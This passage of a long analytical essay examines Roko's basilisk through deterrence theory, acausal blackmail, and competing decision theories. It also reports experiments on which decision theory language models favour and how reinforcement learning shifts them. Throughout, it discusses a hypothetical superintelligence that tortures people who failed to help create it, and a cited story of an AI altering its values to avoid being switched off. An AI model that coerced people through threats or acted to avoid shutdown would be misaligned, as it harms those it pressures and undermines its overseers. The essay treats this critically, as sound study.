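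Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström give three conditions that would cover most cases where an AI would want to change its utility function. The AI must expect the change to help it do better by its old utility function, it must care about how others will interact with it, and others must be able to observe the change at least in part. A commitment to punish people for choices they have already made fails the first condition. It also fails the third, because the people it was meant to influence could not have observed it.

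An early version of the AI might meet all three conditions. The same paper begins with a story about an AI of roughly human intelligence whose programmers are likely to switch it off. It changes its values while they still have power over it, and makes its code easier to understand so they can see the change. An early system could bind its more powerful successor to punish refusers in the same way, and people could check this before choosing, though they would also have to rule out a hidden mechanism that later restored the old values. But this would be an open threat from an AI that already existed, and the basilisk was strange because its threat came from an AI that did not exist yet.

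Roko answered that a person's accurate forecast of the AI can replace observing it, which gives an AI following timeless decision theory an acausal reason to carry out the punishment. This contradicts the assumption that the AI should judge punishing only by its effects.

### Whether it can be rational to carry out a threat that has failed

Philosophers argued over a similar question during the Cold War. Suppose a country can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating would kill an enormous number of people and protect nobody.

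In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka argued that it could be right to form the intention to retaliate even though acting on it would be wrong. He also thought that a rational and morally good agent might be unable to form that intention. Such an agent knows it will have overwhelming reason not to retaliate, and it can't sincerely intend to do something it expects to reject when the time comes.

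In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention to carry out a threat, allowing for the chance that deterrence will fail, then it is also rational to carry out the threat. In his view, the act is part of a policy that the agent had good reason to adopt, and the agent should not assess it separately.

Ordinary extortion illustrates their disagreement. Suppose an extortionist gains 1,000 if his victim pays, loses 10 if he carries out his threat, and expects the threat to succeed half the time. Nobody pays without a threat. His expected gain from forming the intention to punish is therefore 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 10 = 495. If the victim refuses, he loses 10 by punishing her and nothing by sparing her, so by backward induction he should spare her. On Gauthier's view he should punish her, because the loss of 10 is part of a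 policy with an expected gain of 495.

Kavka's side has the advantage that the extortionist can see, when he acts, that punishing makes things worse by his own standards. But agents who reason Gauthier's way can make threats that other people believe, so they will seldom have to carry them out.

The extortionist forms his intention to punish while the victim is still deciding, but the AI can't form one until everybody has decided. At that point the intention is worth −10 for every refuser and brings in no contributions. Gauthier's argument assumes an intention that was worth forming, and the AI never has one. To apply his argument to the basilisk, one would have to say that the AI should act on the intention that would have been worth forming if the AI had existed earlier. Functional and updateless decision theorists assess policies in roughly this way, but Gauthier's argument doesn't go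 that far.

### Adding follow-through to the inequality

A person who finds the objection convincing may still not be certain of it. The AI's builders might be malicious, or the AI might have a taste for revenge. Let *f* be the probability that the AI follows through, given that someone builds it. Suppose for simplicity that *f* is the same for rewards and punishments. Contributing then has an expected utility of *pfR* − *c* and refusing has one of −*pfP*, so contributing is better when

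*pf*(*R* + *P*) > *c*

In the running example the left side is 0.001 × *f* × 1,000,000, or 1,000*f*. Contributing therefore pays only if *f* exceeds 0.15.

| Probability of follow-through, *f* | Expected punishment for refusing | Better act at a cost of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Contribute |
| 0.5 | 500 | Contribute |
| 0.15 | 150 | Tie |
| 0.05 | 50 | Refuse |
| 0.01 | 10 | Refuse |

We can treat the replies to the objection as separate ways *f* might be above zero. Suppose someone gives a 4 per cent probability to builders who program the punishment in, 4 per cent to an AI that values retribution, 1 per cent to one that punishes for the sake of its reputation, and 1 per cent to every other motive, including acausal ones. If these cases don't overlap, *f* is 0.10 and she should refuse. If she doubles each estimate, *f* is 0.20 and she should contribute. Nobody has a good way to choose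 between these two sets of estimates.

The threshold also depends on the other quantities, since it equals *c* divided by *pP* when there is no reward. If the punishment were ten times worse, contributing would have the higher expected payoff whenever *f* exceeded 0.015. The objection therefore settles the matter only for someone who is sure the AI has none of these motives. For everyone else it reduces the expected punishment, possibly by a great deal, but a large enough imagined punishment can offset the reduction.

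### Which decision theory language models follow

The AI in the two-move game reasons like a causal decision theorist, because it considers only what punishing would cause. Researchers have tested which decision theory current language models' answers favour, and someone might hope to use the results to predict how a future AI would reason.

Most of these tests compare causal with evidential decision theory, but a different comparison matters more to whether the AI would carry out the punishment. Once an evidential decision theorist has seen the human refuse, punishing her would not change its evidence about her choice, so in the two-move game it would spare her, as a causal decision theorist would. The AI would punish her only if it chose a policy as if it had not yet learned what she did, as an updateless agent does, or if it had some other motive.

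The main set of questions is DTBench, which Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test whether a model understands situations like Newcomb's problem. The other 130 have no objectively correct answers and ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

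Models now do well on questions about the theories. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the capability questions correctly, compared with the 40 per cent expected from random guessing.

The 2024 study found that models that understood decision theory better tended to agree more with evidential decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduced this result with the company's recent models. Agreement with evidential decision theory also rose when a model had more computation for its answer.

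A model that agrees with evidential decision theory on these questions may hold a different view, since functional decision theory usually gives the same answers. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that functional and evidential decision theory gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the answers differed, and it chose the functional one 10 times. Twelve cases is a small sample, and Anthropic had no expert labels to check whether the model had applied functional decision theory correctly.

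Models' choices also depend on details of the question. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a blogger's informal test from early 2026, seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. When the blogger reduced the million dollars to $1,001, two of them, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both. The blogger suspected that models which switched had not been reasoning from principle.

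But an evidential decision theorist could switch as well. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is now about $991 for taking one box and about $1,010 for taking both. By Lewis's formula, one-boxing is better only if the predictor is more than 99.95 per cent reliable. The switch is therefore weak evidence about which theory a model follows.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

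Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent when the similarity was 80 per cent, and it returned to defecting when the similarity was higher. Kundu and colleagues also found that some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities, and that Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. A fixed commitment to one decision theory would not easily explain these patterns.

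Training can change a model's leanings quickly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself in groups of 16 attempts, and each attempt's score depended on how it would have done against the others in its group.

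Under this scoring, defecting could never score below the group's average and cooperating could never score above it, so the training favoured defection.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Kimi agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. The experimenters chose an artificial setting to make the effect easy to produce, and they don't know how strong it would be in ordinary training. Even so, a future AI's view of punishment could depend on training that nobody has yet designed, regardless of how today's models answer Newcomb's problem.

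## The view that such threats are possible but should be refused

In the two-move game, the AI spares everyone because it considers only what punishing would cause. Yudkowsky agrees that a causal decision theorist would spare them. But he had proposed replacing causal decision theory with timeless decision theory. In 2014 he pointed out that most arguments for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma also count against the claim that the AI has no reason to punish. He therefore rejected the basilisk on other grounds, arguing that nobody alive knows enough to be its victim and that a rational victim would refuse to give in to the threat.

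The threat at issue is acausal blackmail. The victim and the threatener exchange no messages and have no other causal contact, so the threat works only because each predicts the other.

### How a later agent could blackmail an earlier one

In the story of Alice and Bob, Alice lives first and has read the code of Bob, a program that will run later. Suppose Alice would lose 150 by leaving money for Bob, and he would gain 1,000. If she leaves nothing, he can do something that makes her lose 1,000,000 and makes him lose 10. Alice is certain that Bob will exist.

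If Bob is a causal decision theorist, he can't blackmail Alice. Like the AI in the two-move game, he would have no reason to punish her for refusing. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

An updateless Bob chooses a policy for both cases, money and no money, as if he had not yet learned which case he was in. Alice has worked through his code, so in effect a copy of his decision procedure has already run in her head, and she will have foreseen whatever policy he chooses. Bob therefore considers how Alice would respond to each policy. His payoffs are:

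| Bob's policy | Alice pays if she foresees punishment | Alice never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Punish her if she leaves nothing | 1,000 | −10 |
| Do nothing to her | 0 | 0 |

If Alice would pay, the policy of punishing earns Bob 1,000, and he never has to punish her. If she would never pay, the policy loses him 10, so he does better to leave her alone.

If Bob follows timeless decision theory, he reaches the same result by treating his choice and Alice's forecast of it as linked, like the choices of two copies of the same agent in a prisoner's dilemma. In Roko's argument, the AI is Bob and anyone who has thought carefully about the AI is Alice. The table shows that whether the AI makes the threat depends on both its decision theory and how people like Alice would respond.

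### A policy of refusing

In July 2010, shortly before he deleted Roko's post, Yudkowsky commented under it that there was an obvious equilibrium in which agents accept all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail. He admitted that a proof would have to wait for a better version of timeless decision theory.

Both parts of this policy have the same rationale. Others make more offers to an agent they trust to keep its agreements, and fewer threats against one they expect never to pay a blackmailer. Either habit can leave the agent worse off on a particular occasion. A trader sometimes has to keep her side of a bargain after she has received her share, and someone who refuses a blackmailer may suffer a punishment that a small payment would have prevented. Each habit is worth having if the better treatment it brings outweighs these losses.

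A refuser who makes exceptions can lose the protection that refusing gives. If Alice gives in one time in 50, Bob's policy of punishing her when she refuses is worth 0.02 × 1,000 − 0.98 × 10 = 10.2 to him on average, so he adopts it. Because he loses so little by punishing her, the policy leaves him worse off on average only if she gives in less than about 1 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky has used similar arithmetic for ordinary bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. Suppose the sum is $10, a fair split is $5 each, and the proposer demands $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the proposer averages slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by demanding more than half. He was discussing agents racing to commit first, not the basilisk, but the same reasoning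 applies to blackmail. A blackmailer's fair share is nothing, so a victim should give in so rarely that the blackmailer can't expect a profit.

In the 2010 comment, Yudkowsky also advised against thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. Alice is vulnerable only because she has read Bob's code. Yudkowsky would leave any acausal trade worth making to a friendly AI, a superintelligence that people could trust to pursue good ends. He added that such an AI would probably cancel out whatever a victim of real blackmail had done for the blackmailer. In the table, this would reduce Bob's 1,000 to 0, so he would have no reason to threaten even an Alice who would give in.

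### What the victim would have to know

In a 2014 Reddit reply, Yudkowsky emphasized human ignorance more. He wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

His argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Each player would do best by betraying a partner who cooperates, so neither can safely cooperate without knowing a lot about how the other reasons. Two AIs that knew each other in detail and both wanted to cooperate might manage this. A blackmailing AI is similarly tempted to cheat by bluffing, and the threat can't work as Roko described until the victim rules out a bluff. She has no motive to do so, since success would only give the AI a reason to punish her.

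The argument can be put in terms of the quantities in the two-move game, where *g* is the AI's gain from her help and *k* is what it loses by punishing her. Let *a* be the probability that she contributes if the AI's real policy is to punish refusers, and *b* the probability that she contributes if the AI is bluffing. A real threat is worth *ag* − (1 − *a*)*k* to the AI, and a bluff is worth *bg*. The real threat is better for the AI only if

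*g*(*a* − *b*) > *k*(1 − *a*)

If she can't distinguish a real threat from a bluff, *a* and *b* are equal and the left side is zero. The AI then does better by bluffing. Fear may make her more likely to contribute, but it does so equally whether the threat is real or a bluff, so it gives the AI no reason to punish anyone.

The argument is weaker if punishing takes the AI little effort. With Bob's numbers, *g* is 1,000 and *k* is 10. If she contributes half the time when the threat is real, the AI prefers a real threat whenever *b* is below 0.495, which is only half a percentage point lower. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires that people's forecasts barely depend on what the AI will really do.

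This is plausible for an AI that nobody has designed. Alice could read Bob's code, but the AI's code does not exist yet. People get their ideas about the basilisk from blog posts, fiction and their own reasoning, most of which would be the same whether or not the eventual AI punished anyone. Yudkowsky also said that there were further obstacles, but he kept them to himself in case somebody found a way around them, so nobody else can assess them.

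### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more exact account of how a blackmailer predicts her victim, in an example they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish information incriminating both her and her victim, costing each of them $1,000,000. When the program starts, it sends the victim a letter. The blackmailer can't stop it after that, and the victim can stop it only by paying her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer predicts the victim perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

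A causal decision theorist who receives the letter loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. An evidential decision theorist also pays, because learning that she had paid would be better news than learning that she had refused. The blackmailer foresees this and runs the program. Both victims would have paid in advance for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

A functional decision theorist reasons that the blackmailer has already predicted the output of her decision procedure. If that output is to pay, the letter arrives and she loses $1,000. If it is to refuse, the blackmailer would gain nothing by running the program and would lose $1,000,000, so the letter never arrives and the theorist loses nothing. She therefore refuses, even if she has already received the letter.

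The same reasoning favors refusing even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. If she has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that a policy of paying costs.

| Chance of threatening a refuser by mistake | Average loss from refusing | Loss from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
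| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 |

(The paper gives 0.011 per cent as an error rate at which she should pay. This looks like a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average.)

The break-even error rate is the payment divided by the damage, so it is much higher when the blackmailer demands a lot. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a researcher who threatens to release a virus unless a stock-trading AI pays him $100 million. The virus would cost each of them at least $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein assume that he predicts the AI's response perfectly. If he didn't, and the damage was exactly $150 million, refusing would still be the better policy unless he attacked more than two-thirds of refusers by mistake.

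An evidential decision theorist is also vulnerable to a demand that contains no threat. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, the trading AI thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal will happen and predicts whether the AI would pay him $100 million on request. He sends the request only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. He explains all of this in the request.

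Once the request has arrived, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so an evidential decision theorist pays. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. An AI with a policy of paying loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars on average, while one with a policy of refusing loses 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million.

| | Mechanical blackmail | Request linked to the scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theorist | Pays | Refuses |
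| Evidential decision theorist | Pays | Pays |
| Functional decision theorist | Refuses | Refuses |

The basilisk differs from mechanical blackmail because the person choosing has received no letter and doesn't know whether the AI will exist or what rule it will follow. An evidential decision theorist could therefore treat her refusal as evidence that people like her refuse, and so that the AI won't find threats worthwhile. She might then refuse, as a functional decision theorist would. A causal decision theorist treats the AI's rule as unaffected by her choice, so she contributes if she thinks the AI is likely enough to exist and punish refusers.

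Let *e* be the probability that the AI, if built, punishes her despite her policy of refusing. It replaces the probability of follow-through, so in the running example she should refuse if *e* is below 0.15. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect *e* to be small, because an AI that punishes only where threats bring in help would not punish someone it knows will refuse.

Her policy has no influence on an AI that values retribution for its own sake, or on one whose builders programmed it to punish everyone who failed to help. If such AIs are likely enough, she should contribute under functional decision theory too, just as she should pay a blackmailer whose error rate is too high.

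Refusing also offers less protection against a superintelligence than against the mechanical blackmailer. That blackmailer risks losing $1,000,000 for a chance of $1,000, so running the program is worthwhile only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure of payment. For an AI with Bob's payoffs, the threshold is about 1 per cent. If such an AI can't tell who will give in, threatening everyone could be worthwhile even if only a few people do.

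### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Many academic philosophers reject the advice to refuse once a threat has been made. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anybody. Under functional decision theory, the victim should accept ruin, because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz finds this insane because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for a victim who has already received the demand.

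Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that functional decision theorists end up better off, but Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, refusers do better if their reputation prevents most blackmail, but they might not in a world where someone punishes people for following functional decision theory.

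A commenter under the post objected that a perfectly predictable refuser would never receive the letter, so the case in which she does worse is impossible. The commenter added that if the blackmailer is fallible, refusing goes badly less often than it helps. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. He agreed that selfish functional decision theorists often do better on average across a population, but he didn't think this was the right test. He would compare the theories across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them.

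Another defence of refusing is that the victim may not know whether she is the real person or the blackmailer's model of her. To predict her, the blackmailer may have to model her reading the letter, and the model would seem to itself to be in the same position. If she refuses, she is therefore probably the model, and her refusal prevents the real letter from being sent. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

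In one of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists. Schwarz concludes that in this case people who follow functional decision theory have much worse lives than those who follow causal decision theory.

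He also points out that a causal decision theorist can deter blackmailers by having different desires. If she is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, refusing has the best effects by her own standards, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. The same applies to the basilisk. In the running example, contributing is better than refusing by 850 when the AI is certain to follow through. Someone who cares more than that about not submitting to threats should refuse, whichever decision theory is right.

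William MacAskill makes a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using a bomb instead of a blackmailer. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, would have put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note saying that she had predicted this. The agent is the last person in the universe.

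Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box and burn. If her procedure's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb, which would have saved her $100. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that when an agent is certain what each of her options will bring, she should take the best one.

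A commenter replied that the agent should judge her policy by the probabilities that applied before she saw the bomb. By those probabilities, a policy of taking the left box saves her $100 in nearly every case and leads to her death in one case in a trillion trillion. The disagreement is about whether she should still use those probabilities after seeing the bomb.

MacAskill thinks much of the appeal of refusing comes from confusing acts with dispositions. An agent can have good reason to become the kind of person who refuses blackmail, even if giving in is the right act when a demand arrives. Kavka held a similar view of nuclear retaliation.

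These objections have less force against refusing the basilisk than against refusing a letter. Nobody has seen the AI punish anyone, and Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to a person who thinks the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing. She also still has time to prepare. If a future AI will examine how people responded to the idea before deciding whether to punish them, becoming a firm refuser now could causally influence its decision, so a causal decision theorist could approve of it as a form of precommitment.

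### Whether anyone can prove that refusing works

Nobody has proved whether agents using timeless or updateless decision theory would resist blackmail or give in to it. Updateless decision theory has no complete formal statement, and no one has formally defined the blackmail-free equilibrium that Yudkowsky thought was obvious. He and his colleagues would take a proof that these agents give in as a sign that the theories were wrong, which is reasonable but does not show that the agents would resist.

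Part of the difficulty is that both sides can choose policies, which is why the basilisk game had two equilibria when the players chose complete plans at the start. The AI has a reason to spare a human who will always refuse, but she has a reason to contribute if the AI will always punish refusal. If both carry out these policies, she loses 1,000,000 and the AI loses 10, so she has far more reason to avoid that outcome.

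Yudkowsky thinks that races to commit first happen only between agents who would behave foolishly when they met an opponent who seemed committed. If everyone refused to reward such commitments, nobody would gain by making them. This explains why a population of refusers would be stable, but not how an agent could know that the AI it faces reasons the same way.

There is also no agreed method for calculating what would happen if a decision procedure had a different output. The procedure is a mathematical function, so supposing it had a different output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this as an open problem. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption, so a theory that relied on such reasoning would give no useful advice. He knows of no good account of how else to reason from an impossible supposition.

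The problem matters for the basilisk because *e* depends on it. To estimate how likely the AI is to punish a refuser, she has to work out how the AI's policy would differ if her own procedure had a different output, and no one can calculate that.

The AI might also predict people without modelling their reasoning. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. This predictor doesn't run anything like the chooser's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading a functional decision theorist should take both boxes. Similarly, a future AI might estimate from surveys that 2 per cent of people would give in to a threat. One person's decision procedure would have almost no connection with that estimate, so refusing would do little to prevent the threat. But an AI that knew so little about individuals could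 not have simulated them in detail, which the original story requires.

### Threats and offers

The advice to accept trades and refuse blackmail assumes that people can tell the two apart. A natural way to do so is to compare each outcome with a baseline, which is how things would have gone without the proposal. A proposal is a trade if accepting it leaves someone better off than the baseline, and blackmail if refusing it leaves them worse off.

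The definition is unclear whenever the baseline is unclear. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects to happen, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to treat him.

The basilisk's plan to torture refusers is a threat on almost any baseline, but its promised rewards are harder to classify. Suppose an AI would give contributors 1,000,000 and everyone else 100,000. Compared with a world where nobody builds the AI and everyone gets 0, even refusers gain, so the AI is making an offer. But suppose an AI that ignored who had helped would have given everyone 400,000. On that baseline, a refuser loses 300,000, so the first AI is threatening her.

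The choice of baseline can therefore reverse the advice. At a probability of 0.001, the difference of 900,000 between the two groups has an expected value of 900, more than the 150 a contributor gives up. Someone who sees the proposal as a trade should contribute, but someone who sees it as blackmail has a reason to refuse on principle.

One possible test for a threat is whether the target would be better off if the other party had never hoped to influence her. A victim of mechanical blackmail clearly would be, because the blackmailer would never have run the program. A shopper who turns down a special offer would be no better off. Applying the test to a future AI requires guessing what it would have done if it had wanted nothing from people in the past. Sparing only the contributors is an offer if the AI would otherwise have killed everyone, but giving refusers a smaller share of its wealth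 is a threat if it would otherwise have shared that wealth equally.

Even if the offer is clear, people can't yet check whether the AI would give the promised reward. Someone who accepts beneficial trades in principle can still decline to contribute when they have only imagined the promise.

### The case that the threat works anyway

Some people know these arguments and still think the basilisk could work. One defender replaces Roko's benevolent AI with one that has a simple goal it can achieve only by existing, and considers someone who gives this AI a probability of 0.1 per cent, as in the running example. The defender thinks a person who has already thought about the basilisk in depth, and can't rule it out, would rationally choose to speed up AI development.

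The defender replies to Yudkowsky that a victim needs to understand only the part of a superintelligence's reasoning that determines whether it punishes her. That part might be as simple as "punish her if doing so would make people like her more likely to help." A human can follow that argument, so a human and an AI might both reason this way.

But the AI could run the same argument in an isolated part of its mind and then ignore the result. The defender accepts that if the AI can do this, the human was wrong to think the argument would govern its behaviour. To be a victim, the human has to know that the AI acts on the argument as well as considering it, which requires knowing about the rest of its mind. Yudkowsky said nobody had that knowledge.

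The defender also points out that the basilisk disturbs many people, some of whom seem likely to act on their fear. This is evidence that some people would contribute. But the AI gains from a real threat only if those people would contribute less to an AI that was bluffing, and their fear doesn't show that they would.

The defender suggests that the AI could save resources by punishing refusers in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the worlds in which it exists. But this would weaken the threat. In the running example, the AI would have to punish refusers in more than 15 per cent of those worlds to make contributing worthwhile, unless it made the punishment worse.

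A friendly superintelligence elsewhere in the universe might also retaliate against an AI that punishes people. Suppose the AI expects to lose one millionth of its territory to retaliation. The defender calculates that, to be worthwhile, punishing would have to increase the share of possible worlds containing the AI by at least as much, and finds it very plausible that it could. Nobody has good evidence about the size of either the loss or the increase.

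Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave a more general reason for doubt in his 2023 essay *Acausal normalcy*. He argued that agents who reason about a vast population of other agents would pay more attention to norms that most of that population could accept than to bargains with particular individuals. He expected these norms to resemble ordinary decency, including respect for other agents' boundaries. An AI that tortured people for ignoring an imagined demand would break such a norm and would have to consider how more powerful agents might treat it.

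The defender replies that the norms might not cover humans. People recognise that animals suffer but mostly leave them out of their agreements, because animals can't take part in the bargaining. A superintelligence might exclude humans for a similar reason. It would have some reason for caution, because it could not rule out that more capable agents would exclude it too, but it might accept that risk.

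This reply conflicts with the defender's answer to Yudkowsky, in which a simple understanding of the AI was enough to make a human a victim. The defender says acausal norms also require only a simple understanding of other minds, so humans who understand enough to be blackmailed may understand enough for the norms to include them. The two thresholds could still differ, since a dog can learn to fear punishment without taking part in human agreements. But a dog learns from punishments it has already received, and the AI has not punished anyone.

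## The view that such an AI should not be built

When Roko published the basilisk in July 2010, he was asking what people should do together, rather than how one person could refuse a threat alone. He argued that an AI of one particular design might punish people who knew about it and gave too little. He concluded that nobody should build an AI of that design. Most later accounts present his argument as advice to help the AI.

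### What Roko argued

The design was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at. Programmers can't write down everything that people value, and moral views change, so a fixed list of goals might commit a powerful AI to the mistakes of its time. The AI would instead work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act on the wishes they would share. Yudkowsky has described the idea as obsolete since 2004, but according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, people were still discussing it in 2010 as a plan for a friendly AI.

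The day before he published the basilisk post, Roko had written about people who gave heavily to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which hoped to create such an AI. Some donors' partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. The new post warned that the AI might have precommitted to punish donors who gave too little. The world it created might then be delightful for people who had ignored the danger from AI and hellish for many who had tried to reduce it. Roko called this unjust but typical of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences.

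The weak step in the argument is from idealised human wishes to utilitarianism. People who knew more and had thought for longer might still forbid torturing a few to save many. Yudkowsky replied that torture goes against the values such an AI would follow.

LessWrong users later discussed whether Roko's argument needed a threat from the future. One user said it amounted to the complaint that a utilitarian AI would commit atrocities for the greater good. Trolley problems, in which killing one person saves several, already illustrate that complaint. Another user answered that people who discuss trolley problems seldom imagine themselves tied to the track, whereas the basilisk's victim is the reader. This gives the reader a reason not to want the AI, but it doesn't show that utilitarianism is false. A man held at gunpoint by a utilitarian may wish the gunman weren't one, even if he agrees that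 his own death would make the world happier.

If the AI punished the less generous half of its potential donors, as Roko suggested it might, the whole group could have reason to object to it, even if it brought them large benefits. Suppose ten donors each give 1, the AI gives each donor benefits worth 20, and it imposes a punishment of 100 on five of them. The average donor's payoff is −1 + 20 − 50 = −31. If all ten double their gifts, five are still in the lower half, and the average falls to −32. The group can avoid the punishment only by making sure that nobody builds this AI.

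In the discussion under the post, a commenter called Gerard objected that threats of torture would make people storm the institute's gates rather than donate. Roko agreed and said he was on the side of "the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a design that could not use punishments to influence people who were trying to reduce the risk.

In a passage quoted in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky says that if he had expected some design to torture people who hadn't helped, he would simply have built a different AI. He thus agreed that such an AI should not be built, but he and Roko disagreed about whether the design under discussion would do this.

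### How the argument became advice to contribute

In 2015, LessWrong contributor Rob Bensinger explained how Roko's argument differs from the popular version. Both start from the claim that if people build this AI, it will punish those who didn't help. Someone who takes the AI for granted can use this as a reason to help, while someone who finds the punishment unacceptable can use it as a reason not to build the AI. The claim itself is compatible with either use. Similarly, a friend might tell you "If you sign this contract, the lender can take your house" to urge you to keep up the payments or to persuade you not to sign.

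Bensinger thought it mattered that reports had wrongly described the basilisk as a fundraising argument, because using a bad argument to extort money is much worse than owning a blog where somebody once posted one. He noted that these reports never gave an example of anyone using the basilisk to raise money.

The popular version has some basis in the post, because Roko also suggested that individual donors could satisfy the AI by buying a lottery ticket and promising to donate the winnings. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure". A reader who remembered only the lottery ticket could easily have taken the whole post as advice to donate.

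Few people could check what the post said, because Yudkowsky deleted it and the discussion within four hours. He said the original version had caused psychological damage to some readers. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's scenario but had worried that some variant of it might work, and that he saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. He has since called the deletion a huge mistake.

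LessWrong banned the topic for more than five years. A few months after Roko's post was deleted, an anonymous editor added the topic to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong and inferred from the ban that the site's users believed the argument. RationalWiki's editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and took it for a defence of Yudkowsky's programme. Their account was the main source on the affair for several years because LessWrong's users couldn't discuss it on their own site. The ban also hid the refutations. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says that the deleted discussions were full of counterarguments and that distressed readers wrote to its editors for help.

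In 2014 Slate called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. By the time LessWrong lifted its ban on discussing the basilisk in October 2015, other publications were telling readers that the moral was to help the machines.

Many of these retellings assume that the AI will arrive. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* has Roko ask what people should do if they are certain that AI will become all-powerful. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer says he will work on an AI because its rise is inevitable and it will punish those who didn't help. This assumption rules out the option Roko recommended, which was not to build such an AI.

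### A game among ten people

The AI will exist only if enough people help build it, so Roko's conclusion is easier to assess in a game with many players.

Suppose there are *n* people, each of whom contributes or refuses, and the AI comes to exist only if at least *m* of them contribute. The letters *c*, *R* and *P* mean the same as in the payoff table, and *L* is the loss everyone suffers from living in a world with the punishing AI, whether or not they contributed. If fewer than *m* people contribute, a contributor gets −*c* and a refuser gets 0. If at least *m* do, a contributor gets *R* − *c* − *L* and a refuser gets −*P* − *L*. The game assumes that the AI, once built, rewards contributors and punishes refusers.

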